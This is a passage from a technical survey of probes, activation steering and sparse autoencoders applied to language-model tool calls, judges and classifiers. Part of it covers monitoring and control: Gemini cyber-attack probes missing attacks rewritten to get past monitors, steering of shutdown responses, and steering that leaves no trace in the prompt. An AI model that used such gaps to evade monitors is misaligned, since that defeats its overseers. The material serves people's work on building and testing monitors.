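An agent can also go wrong by answering from memory when it should have called a tool. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a probe for this error at the bank Barclays, using GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before each step of a task at several layers, converted them to sparse features with SAEs, and trained a linear classifier on those features to predict whether the step required a tool. The labels came from a public NVIDIA dataset of multi-step tasks.

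The probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features was right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the original activations were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE version because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning.

In a replay of 760 task episodes, GPT-OSS skipped 34.2% of the tool calls it should have made. When it made a call, it named the right tool 90.8% of the time. Missed calls were therefore a larger problem than wrong tool choices, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of them. On the held-out test, the probe flagged 74% of all the steps that needed a tool, but also 23% of those that didn't. The similar detection rates suggest that the probe works about as well on the calls the model misses as on the rest. The study doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the conversation, which might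 detect the need for a tool just as well.

A second probe rated the risk of the coming action as low, medium or high. Its accuracy on GPT-OSS was 90.3%, little better than the 88.8% from always answering "low". The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, which included sending emails and running system commands. When the researchers applied it to BFCL without retraining, it agreed with the risk labels on fewer than half of the steps for both models. In one trading task, it gave a request for account information an 84% chance of being high-risk. The tool-need probe transferred better, agreeing with the labels on 87.6% of BFCL steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

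Tatsat and Shater also reran the GPT-OSS tool-need probe with the ten most important sparse features set to zero, which changed its prediction on four of ten test steps. This shows which features the probe relies on, but the researchers did not change the activations while the model was generating a call, so they did not test whether the model itself uses those features.

### Steering a tool call

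Wu and colleagues did change activations during generation. Their main test used 15 tools, which gives 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, each with the tool a request needs and a different target tool. Steering with $\alpha$ = 0.7 made the model write the target's full name in 56–78% of pairs across eight models. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Steering with random directions of the same length switched the tool in at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

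These figures measure control over the tool's name, not whether the call makes sense. Most target tools didn't suit the request, and the models filled in the arguments as best they could. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B from translation to the calculator, it answered a request to translate "hello" into French with the expression `translate('hello', 'fr')`. Llama 3.1 8B, asked to set an alarm but steered to the stock-price tool, looked up the ticker "ALRM".

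Even where steering worked, the written call changed all at once as $\alpha$ increased, although the activation moved gradually from one tool vector towards the other. In a small test on Gemma 3 4B, the success rate, measured by whether the first token was right, rose from 0% at $\alpha$ = 0.5 to 95% at 0.7.

Whether steering changes the tool choice depends largely on how the tool's name begins. A single change in the last layer can affect only the next token, because the model computes all later tokens from the unchanged prompt and whatever it has written so far. Four of the 15 tools were `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. If a program steers a weather request towards `get_news`, it raises the score of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then finishes the name as `get_weather`.

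Shared first tokens limit how many pairs of tools steering can switch between. Steering can switch to any of the 11 tools with a unique first token from each of the 14 other tools, which gives 154 pairs. From each of those 11, it can also reach at most one of the four "get" tools, which brings the maximum to 165 of 210 pairs. The three most steerable models reached 161 to 163. Renaming the tools so that each name had a different first token raised the count for Gemma 3 4B from 119 to 187.

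Longer tool lists contain more names that begin alike. On three models, the success rate for steering to the correct full name fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150, although the first token was still right at least 90% of the time. Steering between similar tools was also harder, and no attempt to switch from `send_email` to `send_message` succeeded.

If steering in the last layer only affects the next token, a program could raise that token's score directly, or simply write the token itself. Wu and colleagues compared these methods on the same 210 pairs, counting how often the model wrote the target's name:

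| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, last layer | 120 | 148 | 126 |
| Adding 10 to the first token's logit | 3 | 31 | 99 |
| Adding 20 to the first token's logit | 57 | 136 | 159 |
| Writing the first token | 137 | 165 | 159 |
| Steering, middle layer | 91 | 122 | 54 |

Writing the target tool's first token switched more pairs than last-layer steering on every model. In the middle layers, steering switched far more pairs than a direction that only promotes the target's first token, which switched 2, 45 and 6 pairs on the three models. The tool vectors therefore capture part of the choice before the model turns it into a word. With a much stronger push ($\alpha$ = 2), middle-layer steering switched 188 pairs on Gemma, more than writing the first token did.

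Instead of steering, a program that knows which tool it wants can write the tool's full name into the reply and let the model supply the arguments. On 30 pairs, this produced about as many calls with valid arguments as steering did, or slightly more. Steering also leaves no sign of the intervention in the prompt or the reply, so an operator who uses it on consequential actions would have to log each intervention separately.

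### Finding the right strength

Steering is more useful when the goal is a tendency that a program can't write directly into the reply, such as a warmer tone or more caution. The program then usually adds the same vector at every token the model generates, and the main setting is the strength $\alpha$.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive the results are to steering strength. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 goals on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths, producing 1.4 million replies. A language model then sorted the replies into three groups. For the goal "contains emojis", an ordinary answer without emojis is under-steered, a coherent answer with emojis is a success, and a string of emojis in place of an answer is over-steered.

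As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Across all settings, only 11–23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of steering vector. The best strength varied widely between goals and somewhat less between prompts. It also depended on the model. Vectors taken from a linear probe's weights needed less than a twentieth of the strength on Llama that they needed on the other two models. A developer therefore can't reuse a strength that worked for another goal or model without testing it.

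Testing every steering strength takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the start of a reply. Their method generates a few tokens with steering, runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the activations. The classifier uses this comparison to predict whether the full reply would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. For steering vectors based on a difference of averages, its macro-F1 was about 0.8 on familiar goals and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 averages scores for the three outcomes, each lowered by missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

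The classifier recognised 87–93% of over-steered replies but often mistook successful replies for under-steered ones. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information it used. In a search for a steering strength that works, trying the classifier's 20 most promising candidates succeeded about 98% as often as trying all 45 and required about 11% as many generated tokens. The search still needs a judge to check each full reply. The models tested were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

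### Steering compared with prompting

Recent comparisons mostly favour asking for the behaviour in the prompt over steering, especially when the goal is specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested goals at three levels of detail, for example from expressing enthusiasm, to using celebratory emphasis, to including the word "hooray". It scored each reply from 0 to 4 on the goal, relevance and fluency, then combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

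On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 3.10 overall without examples and 3.12 with three. The best steering method, which learns its vector from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, scored 2.56, and a simpler one that uses a difference of averages scored 1.98. The simpler method scored 2.76 on broad goals, not far behind prompting, but only 0.07 on exact wording, where prompting stayed around 3. Fan and colleagues also found that steering worked worst for surface features such as emojis and punctuation. Software often needs exact control over form, which a prompt or a schema provides more reliably than steering.

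One reason for the gap may be that ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained steering methods to imitate this pattern by choosing a strength for each token. These methods compared well with prompting on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores replies on how clearly they express the target concept, how relevant they are, and how fluent they are.

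AxBench doesn't measure other effects, such as a loss of knowledge or a change in which harmful requests the model refuses. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests for these effects and compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It combined eleven side effects into one score. Any activation-steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than the paper's main prompting method also had larger side effects. For most methods, side effects grew as steering became stronger.

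After training each method in English, they also tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the 2-billion-parameter model's results as changes in scores that range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Gain in target concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
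| Steering with a strength for each token | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Heyman and Vandeputte's method, in the second row, had the strongest effect on the concept, but its replies were much less relevant to the question than those from prompting. The difference of averages had the same small effect in every language, but the loss of relevance more than doubled outside English. A developer who checks only whether the target behaviour is still present would miss this loss.

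These comparisons cover small and medium-sized open models, and Yang and colleagues' ranking depends on how they weight the side effects. They still see a use for steering, because its strength is adjustable and it can produce stronger effects than their prompts did. Steering can also help when an instruction would defeat its own purpose. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, telling the model to ignore signs of a test might have drawn its attention to them.

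### Steering only when a condition is met

Side effects matter less if a program steers only the inputs that need it. It can do this by multiplying the change by a gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + g(h_t)\,\alpha v$$

*GAPS* (2026) describes an early version of gated steering called CAST, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025. CAST's gate is 1 if the activation is sufficiently aligned with a "condition" direction and 0 otherwise. The gate is therefore a readout with a threshold, and it triggers the steering. *GAPS* uses a separate gate for each entry of the activation. It changes an entry only if that entry helps to distinguish the unwanted concept from the wanted one and its current value looks more like the unwanted concept.

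*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also adjusts the steering strength. It uses a classifier to check whether a request is about shutting the model down. If so, the program tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough and meets a condition on the model's output probabilities.

The gate's errors affect what the user sees. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests need steering, and the gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The program steers 90 of the 100 requests that need it and 198 of the 9,900 that don't. Without a gate, it would steer all 9,900, so the gate prevents 98% of the unnecessary changes but misses ten requests that need steering.

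A gate can also weaken steering on unfamiliar inputs. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) scores how poorly the data used to build the steering vector covers a new prompt, then compares that score with those of a set of reference prompts. Steering keeps its full strength up to a chosen percentile, weakens steadily above it and stops when the score exceeds every reference score. If the chosen percentile is the 90th, a prompt at the 95th gets half the usual strength. This limits the damage a vector can do on inputs its developer never tested. But if steering is meant to prevent harmful behaviour, those inputs also lose that protection, so the program needs another safeguard for them.

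## Sparse features as named inputs

Unlike the probes and tool vectors described so far, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need examples of what it detects, so someone can train it once and publish its features as a dictionary with readable names. A developer could then look up "beverages" and have a program act whenever that feature is active.

*Why you should care about AI interpretability* (Bissell, 2025) demonstrates such a program on a Llama model. Bissell worked for Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models. The program monitored a feature for beverages and consumer brands while the model answered a question about what to drink with pizza. The feature became active when the model got to soft drinks, after some general remarks. The program then inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, and the model did so in the rest of its reply. Bissell did not show what the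 model would have written without the instruction, and the same instruction in the original prompt might have worked just as well.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. For an activation $h$, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard form, lightly adapted here:

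$$f = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f$ holds one value per feature, and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are learned. The function $\phi$ sets many values to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, does this to every negative value. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, so $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training minimises

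$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The sum penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values for each activation. Many also add a term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions, with values 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with value 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

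With ReLU, each feature value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. A linear probe does the same calculation without that last step, but its weights are learned from labels. A feature's weights are learned by reconstructing activations, and nothing in the loss rewards a feature for matching a concept that a developer cares about.

### Where the names come from

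The features of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no names, and another language model usually names them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure. They collected up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description. A separate GPT-4o-mini then read the description and guessed which of 100 passages activated the feature. Fifty did, so random guessing would score 0.5. Features from one type of trained SAE averaged 0.90.

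A score of 0.90 is a poor guide to how many relevant passages a program would catch. Suppose a description fits 45 of the 50 active passages and 5 of the 50 inactive ones. Suppose also that the feature is active on one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Among 100,000 passages, the feature is active on 100, of which 90 fit the description, but 9,990 of the inactive passages fit it too. A program that used the feature to find passages that fit the description would therefore miss 99% of them. If all ten wrong guesses had been about active passages instead, the score would still be 0.90, but the program would miss almost none.

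*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis that needs testing on difficult cases. One description may fit several unrelated features. An SAE may also split a concept across several features, or a specialised feature may activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for dogs might stay inactive on a text about golden retrievers because a golden-retriever feature activates instead. An inactive feature is therefore not good evidence that the concept is absent.

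### Predicting the quality of summaries

A developer who has labels can ignore the features' names and choose the features that best predict the labels. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Their judges, versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters each, rated 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval benchmark on a scale of 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Each judge's score was its probability-weighted rating, rounded to a whole number.

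The researchers saved the activation at the last token of each prompt, from a layer near the end of the network, and ran it through a published SAE. Using expert ratings of 1,280 training summaries, they kept the features that were active unusually often on either good or bad summaries. For each criterion, this left 42 to 87 of the 16,384 features for Gemma 3 and 44 to 75 of the 81,920 features for Qwen 3.5. With shuffled ratings, fewer than six features per criterion passed on average, so most of the selected features track the ratings.

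They then trained one probe on the selected features and another on the whole activation, and tested both on the other 320 summaries. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Judge | Judge's own score | Probe on whole activation | Probe on selected features |
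|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Gemma 3 | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| Coherence | Qwen 3.5 | 0.590 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | Gemma 3 | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Consistency | Qwen 3.5 | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | Gemma 3 | −0.419 | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| Fluency | Qwen 3.5 | −0.106 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | Gemma 3 | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.538 |
| Relevance | Qwen 3.5 | 0.521 | 0.578 | 0.592 |

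The feature probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own score did in seven of the eight cases, although the two differences on relevance are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is Gemma 3 on consistency, where the judge's own score was better by 0.082, so replacing all of Gemma's scores with probes would have made the judge worse at catching factual errors.

The SAE did little to improve the probe, but it reduced more than 5,000 numbers to a few dozen with almost no loss of accuracy. The feature probe and the whole-activation probe differ by more than twice the standard deviation of the difference in only one case, Qwen 3.5 on consistency.

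The negative fluency results probably reflect the rubric more than the judges' ability. Under the researchers' rubric, only summaries without formatting problems could get a 5, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. The experts don't seem to have minded, since their median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' rating only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%, and both usually rated too low. Their unrounded scores still had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings (0.25 and 0.30), so the judges were better at ranking the summaries than at placing them on the scale.

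A developer can correct much of this without activations. Haldar and colleagues trained a classifier on the same expert ratings but gave it only the judge's probabilities for the five scores. On fluency, it reached 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5, closing 82% and 71% of the gap between the judge's score and the feature probe. They did not try a rubric that ignores capital letters, which is worth trying before training anything.

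The data split may also favour the probes. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, each from a different summarisation system, and the same articles and systems appear in both the training and test data. On average, about 13 of the 16 summaries of an article were in the training data. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the article, or a system that usually writes bad summaries. The systems are the greater concern, because differences between them account for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, while differences between articles account for almost none. A classifier that used 13 surface properties, such as length and punctuation, reached at most 0.138, so crude differences in style are unlikely to explain the probes' results. Testing the probes on systems absent from the training data would be a better check.

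### Useful features with unrelated names

A developer would not have found these features by their descriptions. Haldar and colleagues looked up the 140 distinct features they had selected for Gemma 3 on Neuronpedia, a public site that lists feature descriptions. They found descriptions for 113, of which 36 referred to numbers or quantities and 21 to code or markup. Nearly all the rest had no obvious connection with judging text. A keyword search for terms related to the four criteria matched 13% of the entries, mostly by accident. For example, "code structure delimiters" matched because it contains the word "structure". Only a few descriptions were relevant, such as "writing style, tone, and polish".

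The mismatch has plausible explanations. The researchers read the activation just before the judge writes a number, when features related to numbers are likely to be active. A small language model wrote the descriptions based on general web text, and a feature that responds to numerals there may vary with summary quality when a judge is about to write a score. A developer who searched for "coherence" would have missed almost all the useful features and would have needed the expert ratings to find them. The result also weakens the case that people can audit SAE probes, which is the benefit for which Tatsat and Shater accepted lower accuracy in their probe for missed tool calls. An auditor who sees that a quality score depends on "python code" learns little about what the probe detects.

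### Features compared with ordinary probes

Doubts about SAEs as classifiers grew in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on the original activations. Some earlier studies had reported an advantage, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a positive result on Gemma came from a comparison with probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes that used attention to combine all the tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results on practical tasks that year.

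These results have two possible explanations. Language models may not store concepts along the fixed directions that SAEs are designed to find, or the directions may exist and SAEs fail to find them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the second explanation in February 2026 with artificial activations, which they built by adding up known directions. Their benchmark has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a more general feature is active.

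They matched each SAE feature to the closest true feature and measured how well it detected that feature, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of detections that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of true cases detected. The best type of SAE peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Allowing more SAE features to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision. The SAEs that reconstructed the activations most accurately were poor detectors, so accurate reconstruction is not a reason to trust a feature.

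Some gap is expected because only the probes had labels. The researchers also deliberately gave the SAEs only a quarter as many features as the data, because they assume that a real language model has more features than any SAE trained on it. The gap shows that SAEs can fall short even when every concept has its own direction, but because of this setup, it doesn't show how much worse an SAE would be than a probe in a given product.

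### Comparison with random features

Korznikov and colleagues, also in February 2026, asked how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it learns. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma 2 2B but kept part of each one random. In one version, every decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The best partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on the description test, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts.

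These SAEs could still learn a good deal, because the encoder was free to learn and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. The version with a random encoder is a more relevant comparison for a program that reads features, because the encoder produces the values it reads. That version's best single features detected concepts with 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for a trained SAE, but only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on the description test. Training therefore seems to affect how well a feature fits its description more than it affects the accuracy of the single best feature.

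The random encoder does so well because it has so many features. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and the test uses labels to choose the best one. A developer who picks a feature this way should compare it with the best of an equally large set of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

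### Better dictionaries

Researchers who still see promise in SAEs hope that better training will close the gap, and results do vary with the training method. In a synthetic test with 3,200 equally common features, Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE that keeps a fixed number of active features per input recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the same method recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. But the Matryoshka SAE, one of those three other types, was the best detector in *SynthSAEBench*. Since the ranking changes from one artificial dataset to the next, developers can't use these tests to predict which SAE will work best on a real model.

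*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failures come from the way SAEs learn their dictionaries, and that linear probes also have a weakness. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a straight boundary between two classes of concepts can become curved in the activations. This may not show in a linear probe's results until concepts appear in a new combination. Suppose the training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe for concept 1 may learn to rely partly on concept 2, and then fail when 1 appears with 3.

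Their alternative, sparse coding, replaces the encoder's single calculation with a search for the best feature values for each activation:

$$f^\star = \arg\min_{f}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - W f \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert f_i \rvert$$

Here $W$ is the dictionary of directions. On artificial data, sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 concepts, it reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, the learned dictionary was poor and the probe did better. Running the same search with an SAE's dictionary helped little, so the researchers attribute the errors more to the dictionary than to the encoder.

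The gains on real activations are small. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on sparse codes averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for classifiers on SAE features. These tasks don't test unseen combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that tests them in natural language. The method also needs labels for the final classifier and a separate search for every input, so it loses much of the convenience of named features.

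### Using features to decide what to probe for

A dictionary can be useful even if its features make poor detectors. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing Peng and colleagues (2025), note that it can support exploration beyond any prediction task chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion from its own work.

The developer of the deception probe that had learned to detect sales talk could compare the features active on flagged and unflagged replies, then read the passages that activate the features that differ most. If a feature for car sales differed most, the developer would know to collect lies and honest replies on the same subject and retrain the probe. A misleading feature name does less harm here, because the developer reads the passages and then tests the idea on labelled data. Haldar and colleagues likewise recommend their feature probes for finding where a judge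 goes wrong, not for replacing it.

### What happened to Ember

In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that let developers read and change features in two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. In the announcement, Goodfire called features Ember's "core interface" and gave an example of a classifier for the sentiment of financial text. The classifier used three features, named "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was 75% accurate. The announcement doesn't include the accuracy of an ordinary probe on the same data, so it is hard to know whether 75% is good. Bissell reported in 2025 that the Japanese company Rakuten was using Ember to detect personal information in a chatbot.

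*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire's page for a preview that came before Ember, carries a February 2026 notice: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Deprecation means that Goodfire advises people to stop using them. The notice doesn't mention Ember, but the write-up of Bissell's talk applies it to the Ember interfaces shown there. The notice gives no reason or shutdown date, so it is not evidence that Ember failed because features made poor classifiers. Goodfire's staff did know that SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 interview with Bissell and a colleague, list the reasons for this among its topics.

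Goodfire has since moved to a different kind of product. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging models, with an agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 per user per month for business customers. Silico still breaks models down into features, but its main purpose is to help people study and improve models, not to send feature values to an application.

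Developers can still build a feature listener by running an open model with a published SAE, such as those Haldar and colleagues used, but they may not find names for the features in the layer they want to read. For that study's Qwen 3.5 dictionary, Neuronpedia has descriptions only for layer 31, while the study's probes read layer 53.

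## When the inputs change

Distribution shift is the difference between the examples a probe was trained on and the inputs users send. A longer prompt, an unfamiliar topic or a different programming language can each cause it. Some shifts also reduce the accuracy of a model that reads the text, so a drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't justify replacing it with such a model until someone has tested both on the same inputs.

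### How a probe can fail when the information is still there

In a simplified example, activations have only two entries and can be plotted as points on a plane. For geography questions, true statements lie around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0). A probe trained on them learns weights (1, 0), so its score is the horizontal position. For legal questions, true statements lie around (0, 1) and false ones around (0, −1). A probe could separate these just as easily, but only by their vertical position. The geography probe scores every legal statement near zero, whether true or false, so its AUROC is 0.5. In a third setting, true statements lie around (−1, 2) and false ones around (1, −2), and the geography probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

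A probe with weights (1, 1) would work in all three settings, because it always scores true statements 1 and false ones −1. But training on geography examples alone does not favor these weights over (1, 0), so a developer needs examples from several settings to find them.

A shift can also move every point without changing the direction that separates true statements from false ones. If true statements lie around (5, 0) and false ones around (3, 0), the geography probe still ranks them perfectly, but a threshold of zero classifies them all as true. Moving the threshold to 4 fixes this, whereas the legal questions and the third setting require new training.

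In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B's representations of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and also worked well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model had dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so there was a shared direction that the narrower probes had missed.

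The researchers could explain almost all of the variation in transfer by comparing the weights of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, with this measure:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which weights all directions equally, even those along which the activations hardly vary. Computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new setting, so it is useful for explaining a failure but not for predicting one.

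The wording of the prompt can also affect how well a probe transfers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred only weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instructions. The AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to assess truth. Probes still failed on harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements overlapped too much.

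A probe may score lower on new inputs because the direction has changed or because those inputs contain less information about the property. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe could explain 0.64 of the variation in one statistical quantity before a shift in the inputs and 0.40 after it, and the raw scores were compatible with both explanations. Training a second probe on the new inputs can help distinguish them. If the second probe does well, the information is present and the old probe fails to pick it up.

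### Cyber-attack probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber-attack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using several test sets that each differed in kind from the training data. The training data contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The ordinary harmless training prompts came from one Google product, while those in the test came from another and were all about coding. The long test prompts combined a short request with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

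The table shows error rates in per cent. The last column is the team's weighted average of nine error rates, five of which are not shown.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 33.87 | 2.21 |
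| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Selected probe (attention-weighted windows) | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 1.17 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
| Mean linear probe | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Moving-average probe | 13.55 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
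| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 82.14 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 38.52 | 38.14 |

Length had the largest effect. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks and the attention probe missed 87.88%, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. The MultiMax probe in the last row missed none but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts, which makes it useless as a filter. Reading the text was also unreliable for long attacks, since Flash-Lite missed more than half of them. The selected probe missed fewer than any of the prompted models but raised a few more false alarms.

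Text worked better on the other two shifts. Flash missed 13.51% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.65% of the attacks rewritten to get past monitors, in both cases about half as many as the selected probe. The moving-average probe missed even fewer, but it flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so these results don't show how much adding more would help.

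Flash and Pro had a lower weighted error than every probe. The paper's text says that one of the probes beats all the language models, but the results table gives that probe an error of 2.50%. The ranking also depends on the weights. Under the team's earlier weights, which counted a missed attack one-fifth as much, the selected probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. Developers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the weights, while the prompted models return a fixed decision. With its threshold adjusted this way, however, the probe missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks.

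### Predicting wrong answers on unfamiliar tasks

Some probes predict whether a model's answer is right, which is a less obvious property than the topic of a prompt. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained each probe on 1,800 examples and made the training data less and less like the test data. Of the six test datasets, three required short answers to questions and the rest required longer answers or summaries.

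The researchers measured how well each probe could pick out bad answers. They discarded answers from the most uncertain to the least, tracked the average correctness of those that remained, and computed the area under the resulting curve (AUC). The prediction–rejection ratio compares this area with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

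A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. The simplest alternative to a probe is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. This requires token probabilities but no training, so a change in the training data can't affect it. The table shows the results for Llama with a small neural-network probe on a middle layer.

| Training data for the probe | Probe, short answers | Output probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Output probability, long answers |
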